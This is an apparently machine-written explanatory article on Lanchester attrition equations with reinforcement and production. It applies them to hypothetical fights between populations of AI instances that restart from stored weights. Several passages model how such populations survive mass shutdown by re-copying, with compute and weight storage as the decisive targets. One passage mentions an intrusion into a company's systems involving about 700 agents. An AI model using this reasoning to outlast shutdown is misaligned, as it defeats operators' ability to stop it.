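# Attrition models with reinforcement and production when AI instances can be re-copied

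## Attrition equations and what changes when a lost unit can be restarted

An attrition model is a set of equations for two forces that destroy each other. It calculates how many units each side has left at any time from the starting numbers and the rate at which one unit puts opponents out of action. Military analysts have applied such models to infantry, tanks, ships and aircraft for over a century, and biologists have used them to study fights between ant colonies. In principle the equations also fit two populations of AI programs that shut each other down, although a program, unlike a soldier, can be restarted from a stored copy.

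Lanchester and Osipov each worked out what most people now call the Lanchester equations during the First World War, apparently without knowing of each other. Lanchester's *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916) reprinted articles from the British journal *Engineering*, where the central result had appeared on 2 October 1914. Osipov's *The Influence of the Numerical Strength of Engaged Forces in Their Casualties* (1915) reached the same equations in a Russian military journal the following summer. Robert Helmbold and Allan Rehm, who translated the Russian articles into English, judge from internal evidence that Osipov had not seen Lanchester's work. In the US Navy, J. V. Chase had already used calculus in a 1902 staff paper that stayed classified until 1972, and Bradley Fiske had published a step-by-step version in 1905.

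### The aimed-fire equations

Call the sides X and Y, and let x and y be the number of units each has in action at a given time. One Y unit destroys a of X's units per unit of time; one X unit destroys b of Y's. Suppose every unit can see and fire at every opponent. Then X's losses depend only on how many Y units are firing, and the reverse:

dx/dt = −ay

dy/dt = −bx

Osipov gives a good example of this. Suppose 1,000 riflemen face 800, all equally skilled, and each man hits one opponent per 25 units of time (so a = b = 0.04). In the first unit of time, the larger force loses 32 men and the smaller loses 40, leaving 968 against 760. In the next, the losses are 30 and 39. The gap has grown from 200 to 217, and it keeps growing because the smaller force has fewer rifles left to return fire.

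To see where this ends, look at the quantity bx² − ay². Its rate of change is 2bx(dx/dt) − 2ay(dy/dt). Substituting the two equations turns that into −2abxy + 2abxy, which is zero. So bx² − ay² keeps its starting value for the whole fight. If that value is positive, X cannot be the side that runs out, since at x = 0 the quantity would be −ay², which is never positive. Y runs out instead, and X is left with

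√(x₀² − (a/b)y₀²)

units, where x₀ and y₀ are the starting numbers. In Osipov's example that is √(1,000² − 800²), or 600 men. (Slavík and Švígler (2026), in *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields*, give the same derivation in modern notation, and credit both originators.)

Under the square law, which applies to aimed fire, a side's strength is the effectiveness of one unit times the square of the number of units. Doubling the number of units therefore increases strength as much as quadrupling the effectiveness of each one. A force that faces three times its own number needs units nine times as effective to be evenly matched.

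Strength grows with the square of numbers because a larger force delivers more fire and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets, so each unit survives to fire for longer. Lanchester explains this with machine guns. Suppose one machine-gunner does the damage of sixteen riflemen. Under the square law, replacing a battalion of 1,000 riflemen takes 250 machine-gunners, not the 63 or so you would get by dividing 1,000 by 16. Each of the 250 gunners draws the fire that four riflemen would otherwise have shared, so he lasts a quarter as long and does the work of four riflemen instead of sixteen.

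The standard illustration is a battle against a divided force, which Morse and Kimball (1951) took from Lanchester in *Methods of Operations Research*. Red and Blue each have 1,000 equally effective men. If everyone fights at once, the result is a draw. If Red instead fights Blue in two halves of 500, one after the other, it defeats the first half with √(1,000² − 500²) ≈ 866 men left. Those 866 then defeat the remaining 500, and about 707 survive, so Red loses about 293 men while wiping out a force as large as its own.

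Blue had the same number of men with the same weapons in both versions. It did worse when split because the second 500 contributed no fire while the first 500 were dying. Under the square law, this halved Blue's strength, since 500² + 500² is half of 1,000². MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, gives the general rule that a force that has to fight in N equal parts, one after another, has its strength divided by N. Blue's second half, which arrives too late to fight alongside the first, is the closest thing in the classical theory to a reinforcement.

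How late is too late? The natural yardstick is the attrition time, T = 1/√(ab), the time scale on which the two forces destroy each other. In Osipov's example T is 25 units of time. The lecture notes *Lanchestrian Models of Human Combat* give a formula for how long a fight to the finish takes, which in the present notation is

(T/2) · ln[(√b·x₀ + √a·y₀) / (√b·x₀ − √a·y₀)]

when X wins. Here is what that implies for Red and Blue, as a calculation for illustration: the first fight lasts about 0.55T and the second about 0.66T, so the whole thing is over in roughly 1.2T. If each man took ten minutes on average to hit one opponent (an invented figure), that would be twelve minutes. Replacements that turn up in two minutes would join the fight. Replacements that turn up tomorrow would find 707 Red waiting for them.

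### Duels and unaimed fire

The square law applies only when many units can attack one. Lanchester contrasted this with ancient warfare, where a man with a sword ordinarily fought one other man with a sword. A general could bring twice as many men to the field, but the extra men waited behind the line for a place. Each side then loses a fixed average number of men per duel, whatever the totals are, so bx − ay stays constant. This is the linear law, under which a side's strength is its unit effectiveness times its numbers.

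If the divided battle is fought with swords instead, Red's 1,000 men lose 500 in killing the first 500 Blue. The remaining 500 Red then meet 500 fresh Blue on equal terms, so Red gains nothing from dividing Blue's force.

Unaimed fire gives the same law for a different reason. If Y's guns shell an area without seeing anyone in it, the number of hits depends on how many guns are firing and how many X units are in the area. So dx/dt = −axy and dy/dt = −bxy, where a and b now stand for losses per pair of opposing units, and bx − ay is again constant. *Lanchestrian Models of Human Combat* points out that the law also applies when attackers must hunt down targets one at a time, if the targets get harder to find as they get fewer.

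In a mixed case such as an ambush, one side aims and the other fires blind. The same lecture notes give an example of 10 hidden fighters against 100 exposed ones, where hiding makes each of the 10 a thousand times as effective. The hidden side wins with 5 fighters left. Whether a side can find its targets may therefore matter more than how many units it has, which is relevant to programs that might be running on any of a very large number of machines.

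### How well the equations fit real battles

The square law does not predict numbers very well. Osipov was the first to check it, using 38 battles from 1805 to 1905. The larger force won 28 of them, which gives the law some support. But the larger force took the heavier casualties in 14 of the 38, which could never happen under the square law if the fighters were equal. Osipov found that a weaker dependence on numbers, equivalent to replacing the square with a power of 3/2, fitted considerably better.

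Later work has not supported the exponent. MacKay reviews attempts to fit the equations to Iwo Jima, the Ardennes and the tank battle at Kursk, and concludes that the fit is poor. He finds this unsurprising because the model assumes constant killing without tactics, and nobody keeps accurate hourly records during that kind of fighting. Where good records exist, they tend to cover a series of small, separate engagements. Horwood, MacKay and Price found in data from several air campaigns that aerial combat does not follow a square law either, though it should suit the model best because Lanchester had aircraft in mind. The pattern depends on which side is attacking and which is defending.

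*Lanchestrian Models of Human Combat* summarises the strategist Joshua Epstein's objections to the equations' assumptions. He complained that the equations have both sides fight to the death, without withdrawing or trading ground for time, and that they ignore how crowded attackers can hinder one another. Morse and Kimball acknowledged from the start that the equations were extremely simplified and had a small range of application. They added that the solutions are averages, which become unreliable late in a battle, when chance can wipe out one side sooner than expected.

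Only the equations' qualitative results still hold. A numerical advantage matters more when units can concentrate their fire, and early losses compound. These results make the equations useful for reasoning, but they give little reason to believe a specific figure like 707.

### A destroyed unit stays destroyed

The equations also assume that neither side gains units, so they have no positive terms. *Lanchestrian Models of Human Combat* states that the models include no recruitment or reinforcement, so the numbers on both sides can only fall. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) likewise describes the classical model as one of two isolated sides without reinforcements.

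The square law assumes that a lost unit never fires again, which is a fair approximation for infantry over an afternoon. Spreading the enemy's fire over more targets makes each unit last longer, and this is valuable because losses are permanent. If both sides instead replace every loss immediately, the force sizes x and y never change. The two forces go on destroying each other's units at a steady rate forever, and nobody wins. Even if casualties ran into the millions, you couldn't infer anything about the outcome from the count.

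Real replacement is somewhere in between, and adding terms for it is not hard. MacKay mentions reinforcement as an extension that a first-year undergraduate can solve. For human armies, the new terms represent recruitment, training and factory production, all of which are slow. For AI, they represent re-copying lost instances.

### Instances, weights and inference compute

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, at great expense. After that, anyone who has the file and suitable hardware can run the model.

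An instance is one running copy of the model, with its own task and its own working context, meaning the instructions, documents and partial results it is working from. Any number of instances can run from the same weights. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) mentions about 10,000 agents that OpenAI ran concurrently on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. Inference compute limits how many instances can run at once. This is the hardware and power needed to run instances, as opposed to the computing used to train the model. Lo and Zhao define an instance as the fixed amount of compute needed to run one copy.

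In an attrition model, x and y count running instances, not files. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026), a population model of AI agents, counts copying weights or restarting a system as an addition to the population only if it results in one more active system. A spare copy of the weights on a disk is not a unit in action, just as a blueprint for a tank is not a tank. But turning a blueprint into a tank takes a factory, while turning weights into an instance takes a computer that is switched on and has spare capacity.

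Ending an instance leaves the weights intact because a running instance only reads them. The computer loads a copy of the weights into memory and uses those numbers to calculate each piece of output. *Will AI Trade?* (2025) bases its model of AI agents on the fact that a language model's weights stay fixed during inference. An attacker who kills the process, cuts off its access, or smashes the server therefore removes one running copy but doesn't change a file stored somewhere else. The instance's working context is lost unless something was recording it, just as a word processor still opens after a crash but unsaved work is gone.

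Suppose an opponent shuts down 9,000 of those 10,000 agents. In the equations, x drops from 10,000 to 1,000, and under the square law X's strength drops to a hundredth of what it was. Such a loss would defeat an army, but X might recover within minutes if the hardware still works and belongs to X. If the opponent has wrecked or captured the hardware, X can't restart the agents on it, even though the number of instances lost is the same.

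If a side can replace its losses from storage, the obvious remaining targets are the compute that instances run on and the stored copies of the weights. Time also matters, though less obviously, because even a quick restart leaves a gap during which the other side keeps firing.

No conflict between AI populations has supplied data to test an answer, and the closest published work covers other situations. Crawley and Tanaka include additions and losses in their equations, but no second population that inflicts the losses, and they present the model as a toy theory that still needs experiments. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) studies small groups of real agents, but they compete for access to a scarce shared resource rather than destroy each other. Lo and Zhao describe a 2026 intrusion in which about 700 OpenAI agents took part, but the target was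 a company's production systems, not an opposing force of agents. For AI instances, then, a and b have no measured values, and it isn't known whether a square law, a linear law or neither would describe a fight between them.

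## Reinforcement at a fixed rate

The simplest way to let a force replace its losses is to give it a constant flow of new units. Suppose X gains p units per unit of time and Y gains q, however the fighting is going. With aimed fire, the equations become

dx/dt = p − ay

dy/dt = q − bx

A factory that produces the same number of tanks every month fits these equations fairly well over a season. A side that starts AI instances at a steady rate fits them only while it has spare compute, because the equations don't limit the size of a force.

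### How production enters the square law

Y's numbers stay level when bx = q, which means that X has q/b units in action. Those units destroy Y's new arrivals exactly as fast as they come. Likewise, Y needs p/a units to hold X level. So it helps to track how far each side is above the number it needs for that job:

u = x − q/b

v = y − p/a

Substituting these into the equations makes p and q disappear:

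du/dt = −av

dv/dt = −bu

These equations have the same form as those without reinforcement, so the square law still holds and bu² − av² stays constant. In effect, each side uses part of its force to cancel the other's production and fights with the rest.

However, a surplus can be negative, and squaring it removes the sign, so the side with the larger square can lose. Suppose (with invented numbers) that X starts with 100 units and Y with 200, each side adds 5 a day, and a = b = 0.01. Each side needs 500 units to offset the other's reinforcements, so X is 400 short and Y is 300 short. X has the larger square because its shortfall is larger, and it loses.

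The quantity √b·u − √a·v avoids this problem. Its rate of change is its own value divided by the attrition time T = 1/√(ab), so it grows exponentially and never changes sign. If it starts out positive, X wins. X can run out only while its numbers are falling, which takes more than p/a units of Y. At that moment v would be positive and u would be zero or less, so the quantity would be negative, which is impossible if it started out positive. Because this quantity grows while √b·u + √a·v shrinks towards zero, v has to keep falling until Y runs out.

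Putting x and y back in, and using the fact that √b·q/b equals √a·qT, gives the winning condition. X prevails when

√b(x₀ + pT) > √a(y₀ + qT)

This is the square law with x₀ + pT in place of x₀ and y₀ + qT in place of y₀. Each side's production has the same effect as adding one attrition time's output to its initial strength, even if the fight lasts much longer.

In a hypothetical war, X starts with 1,000 units and adds 5 a day, while Y starts with 600 and adds 10. If each unit on either side destroys 0.01 opponents a day, T is 100 days. X then counts as 1,000 + 500 = 1,500 and Y as 600 + 1,000 = 1,600, so Y wins. If each unit instead destroys 0.05 opponents a day, T is 20 days. X then counts as 1,100 and Y as 800, so X wins. Production is the same in both cases and both sides' weapons improve by the same factor, but the second war ends before Y's higher production can offset its smaller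 starting force.

Solving the equations for the slow war shows that a head count can be misleading. On day 100, X still leads by about 882 units to 654. Y overtakes X only on day 161, and by day 300 X has no units left and Y has about 1,500. In the fast war, Y has no units left after 18 days and X has about 830.

Y starts 400 units behind and produces 5 a day more than X, so without any fighting it would catch up in 80 days. Because units are equally effective here, X wins if T is shorter than 80 days and loses if T is longer.

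It follows that quick replacement is only quick relative to T. A side that starts 100 AI instances a minute adds the equivalent of 1,000 to its initial force if T is ten minutes, but fewer than two if T is one second. (Both values of T are invented.)

The winning condition also depends on p and q being nonnegative. A negative rate would mean that a side is withdrawing units. Taylor (1982), in *Theoretical analysis of the general linear model for Lanchester-type combat*, allowed for withdrawals and found that they make outcomes much harder to predict, because both force sizes can become negative unless the modeler stops applying the equations at the right time.

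The condition can predict the wrong winner. Suppose X starts with 1,000 units and withdraws 5 a day for other work, Y starts with 600 units and has no production, and a = b = 0.01. Under the condition, X's strength is 1,000 − 500 = 500, which is less than 600, so Y should win. But Y runs out on day 110, when X still has 200 units. The condition fails because it counts withdrawals that X would have made only after Y was already beaten. If the equations kept running, Y would go below zero and rise above it again on day 195.

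### Production when neither side can aim

Now add production to the equations for unaimed fire, where a and b stand for losses per pair of opposing units:

dx/dt = p − axy

dy/dt = q − bxy

If we multiply the first equation by b and the second by a, then subtract, the losses cancel. Without production, bx − ay is constant, as in the linear law. With production, it changes at the constant rate bp − aq, so the side with the greater production, weighted by effectiveness, eventually pulls ahead whatever the initial forces were.

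In the made-up war above, X's lead of 400 now shrinks by 5 a day and vanishes on day 80, for any equal values of a and b. Under aimed fire, X could save its lead by speeding up the whole war, but under unaimed fire, faster killing takes the same number of units from both sides and so doesn't affect the lead.

In these equations, the losing side's numbers shrink as the other side grows, because each new unit lasts for less time, but they never reach zero. Real units come only in whole numbers, so a side could be finished for practical purposes while the equations still give it a fraction of a unit.

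If b is 0.01 per pair, the first exchange leaves X with roughly 400 units and Y with only two or three in action at a time, even though Y produces 10 a day. X could use its 80 days in the lead to attack the source of Y's new units. But p and q are fixed in this model, so Y still overtakes X on day 80 if X leaves Y's production alone or can't reach it.

So an early lead can be decisive when units can find and aim at their targets, and it is only temporary when they can't.

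### Morse and Kimball's generalised equations

Morse and Kimball added production because they wanted to describe whole wars and not just battles. They proposed measuring each nation's strength in some common unit, such as the equivalent army division, and time in years. (Computing capacity would also work as the unit.) They then added a term for operational losses, which a force suffers in proportion to its own size. With g and h as the operational loss rates, their equations are

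dx/dt = p − ay − gx

dy/dt = q − bx − hy

where a and b are generally larger than g and h. The same form appears in a teaching text from the MAA, the Mathematical Association of America, which calls the extra terms non-combat losses and lets the reinforcement rates vary over time.

Morse and Kimball's solution is easiest to read when the two sides have the same rates (a = b and g = h). X's total strength is then x₀ + p/(a − g), Y's is y₀ + q/(a − g), and the side with the larger total wins. Without operational losses, 1/(a − g) equals T, and the winning condition is the same as the earlier one.

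Operational losses lengthen the period over which production affects the outcome. They destroy more units in the larger force, which slows the growth of its lead and gives the other side's production more time to make a difference. In Morse and Kimball's worked cases, a is 2 and g is 1 per year, so a full year of production affects the outcome, compared with six months without operational losses.

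In one of these cases, a side starts with half its opponent's strength but three times its production, and it wins despite being outnumbered for more than half the war. This happens, for example, with starting strengths of 2 and 1 and yearly production of 1 and 3. The initially smaller force falls from 1 to about 0.66 in the first five months, draws level after a little over eight months, and wipes out its opponent after about fifteen.

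Morse and Kimball valued results like this mainly for comparison with real wars. They conceded that no combatant's production is exactly constant, and that it had become even less so once bombers could reach factories.

### When reinforcements arrive

Reinforcements often come in batches, and the model can handle this without much trouble. Consider √b·x − √a·y, which is the surplus quantity from before without the shift. Left alone, it grows by a factor of e in each attrition time. A unit that turns up at time t has missed that much growth, so for deciding who wins it counts as only e^(−t/T) of a unit that was there from the start. A unit that is one attrition time late counts for 37%, and one that is two attrition times late counts for 14%. If you add up these discounted values for a constant flow of p units, the total is exactly pT, which is where the pT in the winning condition comes from.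 (For uneven flows, the rule holds only if neither side runs out before its reinforcements arrive.)

Blue's divided army fits this pattern. Its second 500 men joined after 0.55T, so they counted as about 289, giving Blue an effective total of 789 against Red's 1,000. By MacKay's rule for divided forces, 800 units can match 1,600 equally effective ones that arrive in four equal batches, each just as the last is wiped out. *On Compare of Two Types of Battles in Lanchester's Classic Aimed-fire Model* (Ono, 2025) proved that an opponent strong enough to beat the whole army at once wins sooner if the army arrives in equal parts.

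Because of the discount, holding units back makes sense only if waiting produces enough extra units to make up for the delay. With T at 20 days, a ten-day delay has to yield about 65% more units to break even. A commander might have other reasons to keep a reserve, such as not knowing where the enemy will attack, but this model doesn't include geography or uncertainty.

*Direct and inverse solution of the Lanchester square law* (1994) covers arbitrary reinforcement schedules. The direct solution gives the force sizes from the starting conditions, and the inverse solution recovers the attrition rates, which an analyst with battle records would want.

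In *Differential Game for a Class of Warfare Dynamic Systems with Reinforcement*, Chen and Qiu (2014) treat the schedules as choices in a game, where each side's best schedule depends on what the other does. They derive a condition that the best schedules must satisfy and an algorithm for finding them, which they illustrate with a numerical example. This adds to the discount rule, which takes the opponent's schedule as given. But the result can't be more reliable than the equations it is derived from.

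### Iwo Jima

The best-known test of the equations with reinforcement uses the American capture of Iwo Jima in 1945. Engel (1954), in *A Verification of Lanchester's Law*, gave the American side a reinforcement term that changed from day to day and the Japanese side none:

dx/dt = p(t) − ay

dy/dt = −bx

Here x is the number of American troops in action and y the number of Japanese. The battle suited this treatment unusually well because the Americans recorded their landings and casualties every day, the Japanese received no reinforcements, and almost none of the Japanese were left at the end.

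Stymfal (2022), in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law*, repeated the analysis with the same data. The Americans began with 54,000 troops against 21,500 Japanese and landed another 6,000 on day 3 and 13,000 on day 6. Engel estimated b by dividing total Japanese losses by the sum of the daily American strengths over 36 days, which gave 0.0106. He then estimated a in a similar way from the first 29 days, by the end of which the American command had declared the island secure, and got 0.0544.

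At those rates, each Japanese soldier put one American out of action about every 18 days, and each American put one Japanese soldier out of action about every 94 days. A defender was therefore about five times as effective as an attacker. Under the square law, the Americans needed √5.1 ≈ 2.3 times as many troops as the Japanese, or about 49,000, to be evenly matched. They had more than that from the start.

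Engel's rates can also be used to estimate the effect of the later landings. At these rates, T is about 42 days, so troops who landed in the first week counted almost as much as those present from the start. Without the later landings, the original 54,000 would still have won, but the battle would have taken about 62 days instead of 36, and American casualties would have been about 30,700 instead of the recorded 20,900. In the model, the 19,000 additional men prevent nearly 10,000 casualties because, under the square law, a larger force ends the fighting sooner.

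Engel's curve follows the record closely. It ends with 51,916 Americans in action, compared with the true figure of 52,135. Engel judged the fit by eye, and Stymfal later calculated an R² of 0.9937, where 1 is a perfect fit. Samz (1972), in *Some Comments on Engel's "A Verification of Lanchester's Law"*, found that revised figures for the battle also fit closely.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. Engel calculated the rates from the total losses in the same battle, so the curve was bound to end near the recorded final strength. The largest changes in American strength are the two landings, which any model will reproduce because the analyst enters them by hand. Stymfal's R² measures whether the modelled and recorded strengths rise and fall together, so a curve that is too low throughout can still score well.

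Stymfal then fitted other laws to the same data, choosing the best rates for each:

| Law | What a side's losses depend on | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Square, with Engel's rates | Enemy numbers | 0.9937 |
| Square, with the best rates | Enemy numbers | 0.9944 |
| Linear | Enemy numbers times own numbers | 0.9027 |
| Logarithmic | Own numbers only | 0.9414 |

The square law scores highest of these, but even the logarithmic law, in which the size of the enemy force makes no difference, scores above 0.94. When Stymfal let the exponents on the two force sizes vary, a wide range of combinations scored above 0.99.

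Nobody has daily figures for the Japanese, so a model has to match their strength only at the beginning and end of the battle. The linear and square laws give very different curves for Japanese strength in between, and there is no record to show which is more accurate. Stymfal expects that daily Japanese figures would change the scores drastically.

Stymfal also calculated a separately for each day, using Engel's curve for the missing Japanese numbers. The values varied a lot from day to day, which fits poorly with the model's assumption that a is constant. They also drifted downwards over the 36 days, but the drift was no longer statistically significant when Stymfal looked only at the first 29. This gives some support to Engel's decision to leave out the last week when estimating a.

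The square law has fit other battles less well. *Validating Lanchester's square law and other attrition models* (Hartley and Helmbold, 1995) tested it on the Inchon–Seoul campaign of the Korean War and found that a single set of constant rates does not fit. According to Stymfal's review, splitting the campaign into three phases didn't fix this, and Hartley and Helmbold concluded that the law was neither proved nor disproved.

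In *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, Lucas and Turkes (2004) used daily data for both sides. They found that the square, linear and logarithmic laws all fit rather poorly and to about the same degree, so the choice of law hardly matters with the right rates.

*The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) tries to correct the square law using a principle from physics. It reports errors below 0.5% for German strength in the opening phases at Kursk, compared with 7% for the ordinary version. That is a large improvement, but the model was tested on a battle whose course was already known.

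Iwo Jima is a particularly weak test of the reinforcement terms. Only one side received reinforcements, and the last landed on day 6. For the remaining 30 days p and q were both zero, so the battle can't show whether a steady flow of new units has the effect implied by the winning condition.

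## Reinforcement up to a ceiling

A fixed reinforcement rate can't be right for AI instances, because it stays the same whether a force is at full strength or nearly gone. A side whose hardware is all in use can't start another instance, while a side that has just lost half its instances has many idle machines. In *Modelling War*, Bellany (1999) proposed equations in which replacement depends on how far a force is below its maximum size. He argued that major wars last so long because replacement can hold two armies in a stalemate that neither can break by fighting.

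Bellany assumed that each side has a ceiling, which is the largest force that its economy, population and allies can keep in the field. (The idea comes from ecology, where the "carrying capacity" of an environment is the largest population it can support.) Each side sends new troops at a rate proportional to the gap between its ceiling and its present strength. Losses follow the rule for aimed fire. If K and L are the ceilings, the equations are

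dx/dt = r(K − x) − ay

dy/dt = s(L − y) − bx

Here K − x is the number of empty places on X's side, and r is the fraction of them that X refills per unit of time. A place therefore stays empty for an average time of 1/r.

For armies, this is just the simplest rule in which reinforcement falls to zero at the ceiling, and Bellany presents it that way. The rule has a better justification for restarted instances, because their restart rate can be proportional to the number of empty places. K is then the available compute divided by the compute that one instance needs. An attacker who ends an instance without damaging the hardware leaves a place where a fresh copy can run. If each place restarts independently after ten minutes on average, a thousand empty places yield about 100 new instances a minute, and ten empty places yield about one. The rule would fail if all the restarts shared a scarce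 resource, such as a single link to the storage that holds the weights, because the restart rate would then level off however many places were empty.

The first equation multiplies out to rK − rx − ay, which is Morse and Kimball's equation with p = rK and g = r. Bellany acknowledges that only the interpretation is new. Morse and Kimball generally took a to be larger than g, while Bellany was interested in the opposite case, where r is larger than a.

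### When the balance holds

Each side's numbers stay level when its replacements match its losses. Setting dx/dt to zero gives x = K − (a/r)y, and setting dy/dt to zero gives y = L − (b/s)x. Putting the second into the first and collecting the terms in x gives

x* = s(rK − aL)/(rs − ab)

and, by the same steps,

y* = r(sL − bK)/(rs − ab)

Two forces will stay near these values only if the balance can survive a disturbance. Bellany tests this by tracing how a disturbance to one side affects the other and then returns to the first. Suppose Y has 100 units more than its balance level. The fire from those extra units lowers the level that X can hold by 100 × a/r. A smaller X destroys fewer Y units, which raises the level that Y can hold by 100 × ab/(rs). The disturbance shrinks with each round if that increase is less than 100, but grows until one side has nothing left if it is more than 100.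 A stable balance therefore requires rs > ab.

If both sides restart at the same rate, rs > ab means that the average restart time is shorter than the attrition time T. If their rates differ, it means that the geometric mean of the two average restart times is shorter than T. Under fixed-rate reinforcement, T determined how much a side's production counted towards victory, and here it also helps determine whether either side wins.

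Both sides must also have a positive number of units at the balance, which requires rK > aL and sL > bK. X restarts rK units per unit of time when all its places are empty, and Y destroys aL per unit of time when it is at full strength. So rK > aL means that X can recover from zero even against Y at full strength. Bellany lists three conditions, but the first, rs > ab, follows from the other two, because the ceilings K and L cancel when you multiply them together.

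Working through the combinations gives four possible outcomes:

| | Y can come back from zero (sL > bK) | Y can't (sL < bK) |
|---|---|---|
| **X can come back from zero (rK > aL)** | Stable balance at x* and y* | X wins from any start |
| **X can't (rK < aL)** | Y wins from any start | The starting numbers decide |

Each side's initial number of units matters only in the bottom right corner, whereas under the square law it always mattered. Bellany notes that very similar equations describe two species competing for the same food, and ecologists find the same four outcomes there.

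Winning is also less final than before. If Y wins, X still tries to refill its empty places, and its numbers stay at zero only as long as Y keeps destroying each new unit as it appears. Bellany says that an army could not recover from a sudden loss larger than its whole balance strength. This doesn't follow from his equations, in which replacement is fastest when a force is at zero, though it may be true of an expeditionary force that has lost its only harbour. The equations describe a side that restarts AI instances from stored weights better than they describe such a force.

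### The First World War estimate

To show that real wars have met these conditions, Bellany relied on data that John Voevodsky published in 1971. Voevodsky had collected the numbers of frontline personnel in the American Civil War, both world wars, Korea and Vietnam. In each war, strength rose quickly at first and then levelled off, following the curve

S(t) = S∞(1 − e^(−t/τ))

where S∞ is the final level and τ is the time a force takes to reach 63% of it. *War Duration*, a lecture on Bellany's model, explains how Voevodsky tested this. He plotted the logarithm of the remaining gap, S∞ − S, against time, and the points fell very close to a straight line.

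Bellany's equations give the same curve if the two sides have equal rates (a = b and r = s). Adding the equations then shows that the combined force x + y approaches r(K + L)/(r + a) with time constant τ = 1/(r + a). For the First World War, Voevodsky's τ was about 1.3 years, so r + a was about 0.77 per year.

Bellany needed casualty figures to separate r from a. He used the British and French armies on the Western Front, with a starting strength of 2 million and an estimated final strength of 5 million. Over the first 16 months, they permanently lost about 1.6 million men, counting the dead, the captured, the missing and those too badly wounded to return. From these numbers he got a = 0.32 and r = 0.45 a year. The ratio a/r is 0.71, which is below 1, so the model predicts a stalemate.

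This estimate is inconsistent. Bellany took the Allied force after 1.3 years to be 63% of its final level, or about 3.15 million, which is correct only for a force that starts near zero. But the same calculation uses a French starting force of 2 million, and a force of that size following the curve would have reached about 3.9 million by then. Using that figure instead gives a ≈ 0.40, r ≈ 0.37 and a ratio of about 1.06, so the condition for a stable balance narrowly fails.

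The starting strength is uncertain too, and Bellany calls it the most problematic of his figures. France had 1.3 million men under arms when the war began and immediately called up another 1.2 million reservists, not all of them ready to fight. Bellany used a rounded average. The corrected ratio is about 1.5 if the starting strength is 1.3 million and about 0.88 if it is 2.5 million, so the data can't establish whether the Western Front met the condition.

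*War Duration* objects to the assumption of equal rates, calling it "two big ifs". It also points out that Voevodsky found his curve for each side separately, but Bellany's derivation gives it only for the two sides together.

Another problem with using these curves as evidence of stalemate is that the combined force levels off at the same speed whether r is larger or smaller than a, because τ depends only on r + a. One army could be growing at the other's expense while the total barely moved. A force that fills up to its ceiling without any fighting also approaches it exponentially. Voevodsky's data support the idea of a ceiling, but they provide little evidence about whether the balance below it is stable.

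Bellany's remaining evidence is that major wars of the twentieth century tended to last longer than at least one participant had expected. He regards stalemate as the normal state of modern war and explains short wars as cases where the conditions for it did not hold. In the Falklands in 1982, for example, distance made it hard for either side to resupply, so r and s were small.

His wars can also end without a change in the rates. In a stalemate, casualties mount steadily, so each additional year costs about the same. But the longer the war has already lasted, the less reason there is to expect that the next year will end it. Eventually one side finds that continuing isn't worth the cost, and it will be the side for which a settlement is worth less relative to its yearly losses. This might take much longer between populations of AI instances, if a lost instance costs its owner ten minutes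 of idle hardware and some unfinished work. (The other way to end a stalemate, which Bellany stresses most, is to attack the enemy's supply.)

In *Is Ukraine-Russia War Entering the End Game?*, published in the war's fifth year, Turchin uses a model based on the Lanchester equations to forecast that Ukraine will lose, contrary to press reports of a stalemate. Equations of this family can produce either a defeat or a stalemate, depending on the rates, which analysts rarely know during a war.

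### Ten thousand instances on each side

In this example, which uses invented numbers, each side has compute for 10,000 instances (K = L = 10,000) and takes ten minutes on average to restart one (r = s = 6 an hour). Each instance destroys one opponent every two hours (a = b = 0.5 an hour), so T is two hours. Real restart times vary a lot with the size of the model and the state of the hardware.

Since rK is 60,000 an hour and aL is only 5,000, both sides can easily come back from zero, and the balance is stable. Each side keeps

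6 × (60,000 − 5,000)/(36 − 0.25) ≈ 9,230

instances running. You can check this without the formula. At the balance, an instance lasts two hours on average, and then its place stands empty for ten minutes. A place is therefore in use for 120 minutes out of every 130, or 92% of the time.

Each side loses about 4,600 instances an hour, or 110,000 a day, which is eleven times its whole capacity. The number of instances in action on each side doesn't change.

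Suppose Y finds a way to shut down 9,000 of X's instances at once, leaving X with about 230. X is back to about 8,770 after half an hour and within 30 of its old level after an hour. Meanwhile Y gains fewer than 300 instances, because it was already close to its ceiling. A surprise attack like this gives Y an advantage for less than an hour. That could be enough if Y has something else to do in that time, but the attack doesn't change the balance the two sides return to.

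Lasting changes have to come from the rates or the ceilings. The table shows what happens if X manages to change one of them:

| Change | X's instances running | Y's instances running |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,231 | 9,231 |
| X destroys instances twice as fast (b = 1) | 9,296 | 8,451 |
| Y takes twice as long to restart (s = 3) | 9,296 | 8,451 |
| Y has half the places (L = 5,000) | 9,650 | 4,196 |
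| Y has a tenth of the places (L = 1,000) | 9,986 | 168 |

Doubling b has the same effect as halving s, because the balance depends on them only through the ratio b/s. Neither reduces Y much here, since Y refills its places so quickly that most are still in use after the change. Halving L reduces Y far more, to 4,196 instances. To match that by destroying instances faster, X would have to raise b roughly sevenfold, from 0.5 to about 3.6 an hour.

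In the last row, Y has a tenth of X's capacity and still keeps about 170 instances running indefinitely. Under the square law without restarts, 10,000 units would wipe out 1,000 equally effective ones in about twelve minutes. With restarts, X can hold Y at zero only if Y's ceiling is below bK/s, or about 830 places.

All of this depends on quick restarts. Suppose an average restart takes two and a half hours, which is longer than T, instead of ten minutes. Then r = s = 0.4 an hour, and rs is 0.16, which is less than ab at 0.25. The formulas still give a balance at about 4,440 instances a side, but it is unstable. Any difference between the two sides grows by a factor of e every ten hours.

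If X starts with 10,000 instances and Y with 9,900, both sides at first shrink towards 4,440 and look evenly matched. After a day, X leads by about 1,100. After about 45 hours, Y has no instances left. X then climbs back towards its ceiling while destroying every instance that Y restarts. With ten-minute restarts, the initial lead of 100 would have halved in under eight minutes.

The dividing line in this example is a restart time of two hours, and neither result is very dependable near it. Bellany points out that a barely stable balance takes a long time to recover from a disturbance, which leaves more time for chance events to determine the outcome.

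### When neither side can aim

If Y can't tell which machines are running X's instances, the loss term for unaimed fire takes the place of ay. With c as the loss rate per pair of opposing units, X's equation becomes

dx/dt = r(K − x) − cxy

For a given number of Y units, X holds steady at

x = rK/(r + cy)

The equilibrium number of X's instances falls as y grows but never reaches zero. When X has few instances, Y rarely hits one, and X keeps refilling its places at nearly the full rate rK.

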